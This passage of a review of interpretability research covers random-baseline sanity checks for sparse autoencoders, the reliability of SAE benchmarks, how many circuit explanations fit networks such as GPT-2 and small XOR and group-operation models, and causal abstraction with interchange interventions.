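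When some features occurred more often than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK and JumpReLU each found 3 of the 3,200 features but still explained 67% of the variance.

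The percentages for the uneven data make the SAEs look worse than they were. The most common 9% of features account for about 60% of all feature activations, so an SAE can miss most features and still capture most of the activity. If the 43% of features that TopK recovered were the most common ones, they would account for nearly 99% of activations. Uneven frequencies do not explain the failures on the equal-frequency data.

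Korznikov and colleagues point out that, in theory, finding the right sparse dictionary can be computationally intractable, and that several dictionaries may fit the same data. But TopK's success shows that the equal-frequency data contained enough information to identify the features. BatchTopK differs only slightly from TopK, so a small design change can determine whether an SAE finds nearly all the features or almost none.

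The test may also be harder than one on real activations. With 20 active features in only 100 dimensions, the other active features add noise to the dot product of x with any one feature's direction, with a standard deviation of about √20/√100 ≈ 0.45. An active feature contributes about 1, so dozens of the roughly 3,180 inactive features will look as active as a typical active one. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B used about 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, which is far fewer per dimension.

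Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) consider most artificial tests too small and unrealistic, so their *SynthSAEBench* provides a larger one with correlated features and hierarchies. They argue that a design that fails when every feature is a direction by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues tried the same four designs on this data. With 20 active latents, a true feature's best cosine similarity averaged 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others, while explained variance ranged from 0.77 to 0.90. The four designs ranked in the same order on both measures, so reconstruction was useful for comparing SAEs here, even though high explained variance did not mean that an SAE had found the features.

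### Three partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues trained three baselines on real activations. In the frozen decoder, the directions d_j keep their random starting values and only the encoder is trained. In the frozen encoder, the directions w_j, which determine what each latent responds to, stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder are trained. In the soft-frozen decoder, each d_j can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

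They trained these baselines and normal SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. They then compared them on three benchmarks besides reconstruction:

- Interpretability is how accurately a latent's label predicts which of 100 passages activate it.
- Sparse probing finds the single latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession, from other text, and trains a probe on that latent alone.
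- Causal editing replaces latent values for one item with those for another. An ideal edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target attribute and at preserving the others.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
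| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Each baseline figure comes from the best baseline on that benchmark. The soft-frozen decoder scored best on interpretability (0.88 in the detailed results) and causal editing, and the frozen decoder scored best on sparse probing. No single baseline matched the fully trained SAE on all three.

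Across both models, the team made 30 comparisons between a fully trained SAE and a baseline. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on sparse probing and in 20 on causal editing. The comparisons without a significant difference don't show that the SAE and baseline were equal, because there were only three seeds per SAE.

The frozen decoder in the table also contains some information about the network, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to match the overall spread of Gemma's activations. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, explained variance fell from 0.570 to 0.430 and the sparse probing score fell from 0.692 to 0.669.

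### What the baselines leave free to learn

Interpretability and sparse probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a fully trainable encoder, so their latents can learn to respond to meaningful things even if their decoder directions are random. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant baseline for these benchmarks. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, though this is still a substantial share for latents that respond to random directions.

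Causal editing has a different problem, which is that an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails completely at changing the target but preserves everything else. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on sparse probing, yet its causal editing score was 0.485, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. On the later Gemma layer, all the SAEs scored between 0.49 and 0.52. The benchmark could hardly distinguish a working SAE from a broken one in these cases, so the baselines' close scores there mean little. Scores on layer 12 of Gemma vary more. The soft-frozen decoder's 0.728 there is a real success, but the frozen decoder's 0.554 is not far above the 0.5 or so for changing nothing.

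### Lazy training and the 0.8 limit

Korznikov and colleagues introduced the soft-frozen decoder to test a hypothesis they call lazy training, which is that SAEs may reduce their error mostly by slightly adjusting random directions, without discovering new ones. They noticed that a JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, close to its final 0.86, although most of its directions had barely moved. To support the hypothesis, they calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within the 0.8 limit of any latent's starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

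That calculation rules out an exact match, but a direction can learn a lot within the limit. At a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its start d₀, it has the form

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

where u can be any direction perpendicular to d₀. In 2,304 dimensions, a random d₀ is nearly perpendicular to almost any feature, so training can choose u to point almost exactly at that feature. The latent then has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. This is roughly how similar the "starts with S" latent in Gemma was to the direction that a probe found for the same concept.

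Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The table also includes a completely frozen decoder with the same kind of random start, and it lists the maximum length allowed for the learned part of each direction.

| Minimum similarity to start | Longest learned part | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
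| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

They emphasise that the sparse probing and causal editing scores change little between the limits of 0.80 and 0.95, and conclude that neither benchmark is sensitive to what the decoder learns. This seems right for sparse probing, where even the frozen decoder scores as well as the soft-frozen ones. But allowing a learned part of just 0.31 raises explained variance from 0.430 to 0.691 and causal editing from 0.562 to 0.681, so the soft-frozen decoder's success on causal editing depends largely on what it has learned.

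The overlap between SAEs trained from different seeds is further evidence against lazy training as a full explanation. If two latents from separate runs move towards the same feature as far as the 0.8 limit allows, their cosine similarity is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because their random parts are unrelated. To reach the usual matching threshold of 0.7, each needs a learned part of about √0.7 ≈ 0.84, which leaves a similarity of about 0.55 to its own starting direction. Paulo and Belrose found that 30% to 42% of latents passed the 0.7 threshold, so many directions must move well beyond the limit during full training. Lazy training could still explain the latents without a match.

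### How reliable the benchmarks are

The comparison is stronger evidence about the benchmarks than about SAEs. Freezing the decoder lowered explained variance by 28 points but sparse probing accuracy by only 3, so the benchmark score reflected little of what the SAE had lost. Korznikov and colleagues have narrowed their conclusion accordingly. In February 2026 they wrote that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the ICML 2026 version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they conclude that current metrics cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and they describe the work as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

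This distinction matters for their conclusion about TopK. On Gemma, partly frozen TopK SAEs remained competitive with fully trained ones, and the team inferred that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to real activations. But this inference relies on the benchmarks whose value they question. A fully trained TopK SAE could have recovered more of Gemma's features without scoring much better on those benchmarks.

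*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the benchmarks in SAEBench, the standard collection for SAEs. To measure noise, Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Scores from two single runs must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. This threshold was 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent, 0.016 for interpretability and 0.004 for causal editing.

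The frozen decoder's deficit of 0.029 on sparse probing is smaller than that, although averaging over three seeds can reveal somewhat smaller differences. The deficit of 0.02 to 0.03 on interpretability is large enough to be real. On causal editing, the soft-frozen decoder's lead of 0.008 exceeds the noise from rerunning the benchmark. But the lead is negligible because the scores of Korznikov and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 across seeds.

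Chanin then used the artificial data from SynthSAEBench to test whether better SAEs get better scores. Across 35 SAEs, one-latent sparse probing for common features had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. But a version with 16 latents gave nearly every SAE over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Because its scores saturate, the 16-latent version cannot measure how much better one good SAE is than another. Chanin could not test interpretability or causal editing this way because they require real text or a real language model.

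Two other benchmarks in the collection did much worse. Spurious correlation removal measures how well deleting latents rids a probe of an unwanted association, such as one between being a doctor and being male. It ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting latents harms the probe for one class more than the probes for related classes. When Chanin deleted 500 latents at a time, scores on both benchmarks fell as Gemma SAEs received more training.

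Small differences between SAEs were hard to detect even with the better benchmarks. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 metrics could distinguish differences between the variants from random variation. Four measured reconstruction, and two were versions of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of 5. With one latent, the 113-dataset version could detect differences as small as 0.004, so it would give a much clearer result for the frozen decoder.

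### Tests that random dictionaries fail

Some tests do show a large advantage for learned dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE latents to match items across formal systems, such as the same theorem written for two proof checkers. It weights each latent by its rarity, so that a latent active on almost everything counts for little, and ranks the candidates by similarity. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for theorems written in the proof language Lean 4. A value of 1 means the right match always comes first.

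| Dictionary | Matching to HOL Light | Matching to Metamath |
|---|---|---|
| Random, weighted by rarity | 0.349 | 0.146 |
| Learned, unweighted | 0.493 | 0.095 |
| Learned, weighted by rarity | 0.898 | 0.661 |

With weighting, the learned dictionary beat the random one of the same width and sparsity on every task. The learned dictionary sometimes did worse than the weighted random one when it was not weighted itself. Training therefore seems to produce informative rare latents, which a benchmark could miss if common latents dominate its score. The random dictionary apparently had no trained parts, so it was probably easier to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' baselines.

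A stricter naming test also favours learned latents. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, used SAE latents to predict the outcomes of clinical trials. Shen accepted a latent's name only if a second language model could use the name to identify, with high accuracy, the passages that activated the latent. Replacing the SAE with a random dictionary roughly halved the share of the predictor's latents that could be named.

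Li's test, which compares the effects of removing two matched latents, separates learned from random dictionaries most sharply. Pairs from two trained SAEs often passed it, but none of the 3,200 pairs involving a frozen-decoder SAE did in any setting. These pairs could hardly have passed, because a learned direction rarely has a close counterpart among a few thousand random ones. The frozen-decoder SAEs also reconstructed the activations less well and used more active latents, so they differed from the trained SAEs in more than their directions.

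## Circuits: how many explanations fit one network

A sparse autoencoder lists features that a network may contain, but it doesn't explain how the network gets from an input to an answer. Circuit research tries to find the components that produce a particular behaviour and work out what each one does. In networks small enough for researchers to check every possibility, the usual criteria accept many explanations of the same behaviour, some of which contradict one another.

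### How researchers find a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification. They measured the logit difference, the raw score the model gives "Mary" minus the raw score it gives "John". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name got the higher score 99.3% of the time.

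GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. To find the ones that matter, Wang and colleagues used a form of activation patching called path patching. They ran the model on a copy of the sentence with three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and John. They then replaced one head's output on the original sentence with its output on the copy, but only along the routes from that head to the model's output that bypass all other heads. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head was directly helping to produce the right name. Three heads in the later layers stood out. The team then used the same method to find the heads that influence those three, and continued backwards towards the input.

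At each step the team looked at where the new heads attend, guessed what those heads do and tested the guess. The three late heads gave "Mary" an average of 59% of their attention, which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. The team called them name mover heads and tested the guess by calculating what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. The name was among the top five resulting tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

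The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads, induction heads | Signal at the second "John" that the name has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | Use this signal to steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
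| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over if the name movers are removed |

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit by itself, replacing the output of every head outside it with an average. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, a property they call faithfulness. But a simpler circuit, without the negative and backup heads, did about as well on this test, so faithfulness alone was not enough to choose between them.

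They therefore added a stricter test, completeness. If M is the whole model, C the circuit and F the average logit difference, then removing any set of heads K from both should have about the same effect:

F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K)

The simpler circuit fails when K is the name movers, because the model has backups and the circuit does not. Removing the name movers from the full model lowered the logit difference by only 5%. The 26-head circuit passed when K was a random set or one of the named groups. But when the team searched for the most damaging K, they found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

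### Choosing the behaviour and naming the parts

The researchers apply their own concepts before the search begins, when they decide what counts as the behaviour. The logit difference compares only two names, so a head that raises both scores equally doesn't affect it. The substitute sentences keep the original grammar, which hides heads that detect that a name should come next. GPT-2 gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, and the circuit is not meant to explain how the model divides its probability between names and other words. The team also searched only among attention heads, although removing all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task. The circuit is therefore about how GPT-2 chooses between two names, and does not show that GPT-2 treats this choice as a separate task.

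Researchers also bring in their own concepts when they name what they have found. Some names in this circuit have better support than others. Wang and colleagues say they lacked time for some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads. Only four of the eight backup heads closely resembled name movers before the removal. One of the others seemed to track the subjects of clauses, so "backup name mover" describes its behavior after an intervention better than its normal behavior.

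A head's name can also describe its behaviour on the task sentences better than its behaviour on ordinary text. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, examined a head in Pythia-160M that an earlier study of the same task had labelled a previous token head. In 150 passages of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

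Haklay and colleagues built an AI agent to assign roles to the heads of published circuits, and its answers often matched the published ones. This agreement only weakly confirms the published roles, because the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could list the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit and their roles from memory. But the agent did much worse when the team replaced most of its experimental results with noise, so it was not relying on memory alone.

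The same study found better evidence that the groups are real. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. Haklay and colleagues measured the effect of such swaps for every pair of heads and calculated a silhouette score, which is near 1 when heads are much more similar to others in their own group than to those in other groups. Wang and colleagues' groups scored 0.21, while random groups of heads from the same circuit averaged −0.28. Published groups also beat random ones in the four other circuits tested this way, though in one circuit they scored only 0.02. The test supports the grouping but not the names, because the scores don't depend on what the groups are called.

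### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can check every possible circuit in GPT-2, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough to search exhaustively. It tests whether the field's criteria single out one explanation, a property called identifiability.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways, for example by combining "at least one input is 1" with "not both inputs are 1". Explaining the network means finding which simpler logic gates it uses and which neurons compute them. The team followed two strategies that researchers use on larger models.

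The circuit-first strategy was to run every possible subnetwork by itself, keep those that made no errors, and then look for logic gates that matched each neuron's activations, layer by layer. This produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

In the algorithm-first strategy, they started from a formula for XOR and searched for neurons that could be computing its intermediate steps. They accepted a match only if interchange interventions always changed the output as the formula predicted. They tested only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

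Another XOR network of the same size shows how two readings can conflict. It had 59 perfect circuits, one of which had 24 readings. To read a neuron as a logic gate, the team chose a cut-off and treated activations above it as 1 and below it as 0. Two cut-offs worked for one neuron in the first hidden layer.

| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Read with cut-off −0.003 | Read with cut-off 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
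| 0 and 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | Between the cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | | NAND ("not both") | NOR ("neither") |

A second neuron in the same layer behaves in the same way. In one reading the first neuron computes NAND and the second NOR, and in the other reading the roles are reversed. Later neurons then combine the two into

XOR = NAND and not NOR

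Both readings fit the network perfectly, but they disagree about what each neuron does.

This conflict comes partly from the form of explanation the team allowed. Every variable had to be 0 or 1, but the neuron's activation falls into three ranges depending on how many inputs are 1. Describing it as a rough count of the ones would avoid the choice between NAND and NOR. The totals probably also include many near-duplicates, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. The criteria do rule out a lot. In this second network, the team tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain complexity, and only four had a perfect match, though each of those four had several.

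The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm match, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

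Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations per task, whereas larger networks had more. Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute up to six logic gates in parallel. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear change after that. They had expected a fall because a network with more to do has less spare capacity. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so we can't assume that the number of explanations grows with size in them as it did in these tiny networks.

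Some evidence suggests that the problem persists in larger networks. The team trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons and several smaller layers to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so if the earlier layers have at least one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

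### Two accounts of networks that learn group operations

Two research teams, neither using an exhaustive search, reached different conclusions about the same kind of network. The networks had one hidden layer and learned to predict the result of applying any two permutations, or reorderings, of a set of objects in turn. Five objects have 120 permutations, and applying one after another always gives one of the same 120, which makes the set a group.

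Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks using group representations. In this branch of mathematics, a representation is a rule ρ that gives each permutation a matrix, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). An irreducible representation is one that cannot be split into smaller ones. They proposed that the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them in its hidden layer and gives each possible answer c the score

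tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. When c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

They supported this account with measurements and ablations. Two of the group's irreducible representations accounted for nearly everything in the network's input weights, and scores calculated from them explained 84.8% of the variance in its outputs. Removing the part of the hidden layer that corresponded to ρ(ab) for the larger representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the parts they considered noise did not hurt performance.

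In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the simplest case, where the matrices are single numbers. They noticed instead that each neuron's input takes only a few distinct values, which correspond to cosets (sets such as "all permutations that put a certain object in a certain place").

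Their example is a neuron that tests whether the combined permutation moves a particular object to a particular place. Suppose the permutation applied first moves the object to place i, and the other one moves whatever is in place j to the target. The object reaches the target only if i = j. The neuron receives 2i − 6 from one permutation and 6 − 2j from the other, which add up to

2(i − j)

The sum is zero exactly when the object ends up in the target place. A network with enough such tests can identify the whole permutation.

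The hidden layer uses ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so a single neuron gives the same output for i = j and i < j. Stander and colleagues predicted that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would help, since 2|i − j| is zero only when i = j. The average loss over 128 networks fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the representation account does not predict this, and that the patterns Chughtai and colleagues had found are a by-product of cosets.

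Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, re-examined both accounts and concluded that each had correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. They found that a neuron's response to a permutation g has the form

f(g) = aᵀ ρ(g) b

where ρ is an irreducible representation, a and b are vectors, and b belongs to a small set of vectors that the matrices ρ(g) only rearrange. For the larger representation in Chughtai and colleagues' network, this can be a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The formula uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It also produces cosets. If a permutation h leaves b where it is, then ρ(gh)b = ρ(g)b, so the neuron responds identically to g and gh.

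To decide between the accounts, Wu and colleagues tried to turn each into a proof of the network's accuracy. Running all 14,400 pairs of inputs establishes the accuracy, but someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee it with less computation. They wrote a program that builds an idealised network from an explanation, calculates how far the real network could differ from it, and counts the inputs for which that difference is too small to change the answer. Over 100 networks, proofs based on their own account guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4% in about a third of the time needed to run every input. The guarantee was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. The representation account left the key step in the hidden layer unexplained, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee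 from it either.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset account could not be true, and found effects in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them only weakly supported it.

A guarantee near 100% is strong evidence that an explanation captures what the network does. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a guarantee of 0% is much weaker evidence against an explanation, because someone has to translate the informal explanation into a program and may do it too cautiously. Their account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, which Chughtai and colleagues could not explain. On the new account, the more common representation needs at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100.

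*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate, and towards weights of the form aᵀρ(g)b. This supports what all three teams saw in the weights. It doesn't establish Wu and colleagues' full account, because the proof covers networks that square their hidden values instead of using ReLU, and the theorem doesn't require b to belong to the small set that produces cosets.

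*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) uses the original disagreement to argue that review should continue after publication, with a shared platform for reproductions and negative results.

### One task analysed in thousands of ways

Analysts can also disagree when they use the same tool on the same model. Mahale (2026) measured this disagreement in *Explanation Multiplicity*, with the European Union's AI Act in mind. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work, and that documentation could include a circuit. Mahale argues that a circuit is worth little as evidence if a second competent analyst would have submitted an incompatible one.

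The study again used GPT-2 small and indirect object identification. It varied seven choices, including the search method, what to substitute for a removed component, how to score a circuit and how high a score to require. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before the main run. Of the 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required score. A fixed rule then reduced each circuit to a short claim about its size (small, medium or large) and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

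The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs of settings. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the behaviour was in a large circuit in the early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it was in a small circuit in the late layers. In the median pair, the two circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges. The scoring method affected the claims most, but claims still differed in 59.4% of pairs that used the same method.

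Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the disagreement rate fell to 0.27, versus 0.42 for random circuits of the same sizes. Without this adjustment, the random circuits had looked more consistent than the real ones. The search methods therefore do find something in the model, though the results for individual sizes are less reassuring.

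| Edges in circuit | Settings | Disagreement, discovered circuits | Disagreement, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The 10-edge circuits account for about nine-tenths of both overall figures, because they form more than half of the same-size pairs and the largest circuits never disagree. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits are more consistent. This is weak evidence about the model, since a large random circuit touches nearly every component and always leads to the same claim.

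One objection is that the different circuits might carry out the same computation. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same sentences. Their agreement was barely above chance, at 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

This shows that the circuits are not interchangeable, but many of them may not be good explanations. Accuracy rose with circuit size, from 51% (about chance when choosing between two names) to 95%. A third of the accepted settings gave circuits of only 10 edges, and one of the four scoring methods supplied 52% of the accepted circuits because it rejected almost nothing. An analyst who required a circuit to do the task by itself would discard many of them, and the rest might agree more often. The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared.

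### Whether several useful explanations are enough

Some philosophers of science would not see these results as a problem. On a pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict or control a system. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

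The name mover circuit has some predictive value. It implies that GPT-2 finds the right name by noticing which one is repeated, so repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the share of wrong choices rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Mentioning John again instead lowered it to 0.4%. The prediction was correct, although they note that people could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. The result also doesn't support their circuit over the simpler one without backup heads, which implies the same prediction.

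The pragmatic reply works well for the two readings of the XOR neuron, since anyone who wants to predict the network's output can use either. It works less well for Mahale's claims, because someone who wanted to change how GPT-2 chooses a name would look in different parts of the model depending on whether the documentation listed "early layers" or "late layers". Explanations that agree on the sentences used to find them may also differ on others. In the sentences with an extra "Mary", the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original account does not cover.

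A useful explanation is not enough if the aim is to find out what the network itself computes. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simpler explanations would settle the matter, and they question whether one explanation should lose to a completely different one because it has one more node. They suggest requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test and to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. The group-operation networks are an encouraging example. The representation and coset accounts were each useful, and accepting both would have been reasonable, but Wu and colleagues found a more complete explanation by trying to reconcile them.

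## Whether causal tests rule out imposed concepts

Researchers usually respond to doubts about a probe by intervening on the network. Erasing a property, as in amnesic probing, tests only whether the output depends on it. Causal abstraction is stricter because the researcher must also predict what the output will be after the intervention. But the researcher still proposes the concept and decides how to look for it in the activations. If the search method is flexible enough, a network can pass the test for a concept it doesn't have.

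### From an algorithm to a score

The researcher writes down an algorithm that could solve the task, with at least one intermediate variable, and guesses which part of the network holds that variable. The researcher then takes two inputs, a base and a source, and works out what the algorithm would answer on the base if the variable had its value from the source. An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the network by running it on the base while replacing that part's activations with those from the source. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base-source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap.

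Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = cos 20° · x₁ − sin 20° · x₂

h₂ = sin 20° · x₁ + cos 20° · x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive, which is right for all four inputs. Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ holds p and h₂ holds q. The base is "false, true" and the source is "true, true", so swapping p should change the answer to "true". But h₁ from the source is 0.60 and h₂ from the base is 0.94, so the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and answers "false". The guess fails only because the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates it back before the swap, the first coordinate is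 p, the second is q, and every swap gives the right answer.

An alignment map is a function φ that turns activations into such coordinates. It must be reversible so that the researcher can apply φ to both activations, swap the chosen coordinates, and use φ⁻¹ to return to an activation the network can process. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), restricts φ to rotations. It keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

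### The hierarchical equality task

Their main example is a task with four objects, w, x, y and z. The correct answer is "true" if (w = x) = (y = z), meaning both pairs match or neither does. They trained a three-layer network to do this perfectly and compared it with three algorithms that also solve the task but use different intermediate variables. The table gives IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer, where chance is about 0.5.

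| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether w = x and whether y = z | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether w = x | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The identity of w | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

These results are the best of three runs, scored on training data. A search through groups of individual neurons, without a rotation, reached only 0.60 for the two equalities in layer 1.

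Geiger and colleagues then checked whether the coordinates for "w = x" merely stored the identities of the objects. They trained a second rotation to find the identity of w within those coordinates, and it scored 0.51. The network therefore seems to represent whether w and x are the same.

The same check gave a different result for BERT. Geiger and colleagues had fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with a variable for whether one word implies the other reached an IIA of 100%. But using the second rotation, they also found the identity of the first sentence's word within that variable's coordinates, with an IIA of up to 98%. They concluded that BERT had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The first test could not distinguish these possibilities, because swapping both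 words also swaps the relation. An analyst who ran only that test would have attributed to BERT's activations a concept that came from the algorithm.

### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit for the equality task that shows what a more flexible map can do. The circuit stores whether w = x as d, which we can write as +1 if they are equal and −1 if not. It computes the final answer a, also +1 or −1, directly from all four inputs, and has no variable for whether y = z.

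Now let the map turn (d, a) into (d, e), where e = d·a. The new coordinate e is +1 exactly when y = z. If we take d from the source and e from the base, the reverse map gives

a = d_source · e_base

which is what an algorithm with two separate equalities would answer. The circuit passes every swap, although the multiplication that produces the second equality takes place in the map. Whether the circuit really implements that algorithm depends, on Geiger, Harding and Icard's account, on which maps we allow.

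Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any network can be aligned with any algorithm for its task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output can be reached from some activation.
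- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption, that every input has its own activation, resembles one that Pimentel and colleagues used to argue that BERT's activations contain all the information in the text. Here it similarly means that a sufficiently complex map can recover the input from its activation. The map can then put the value of the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and everything else in the others.

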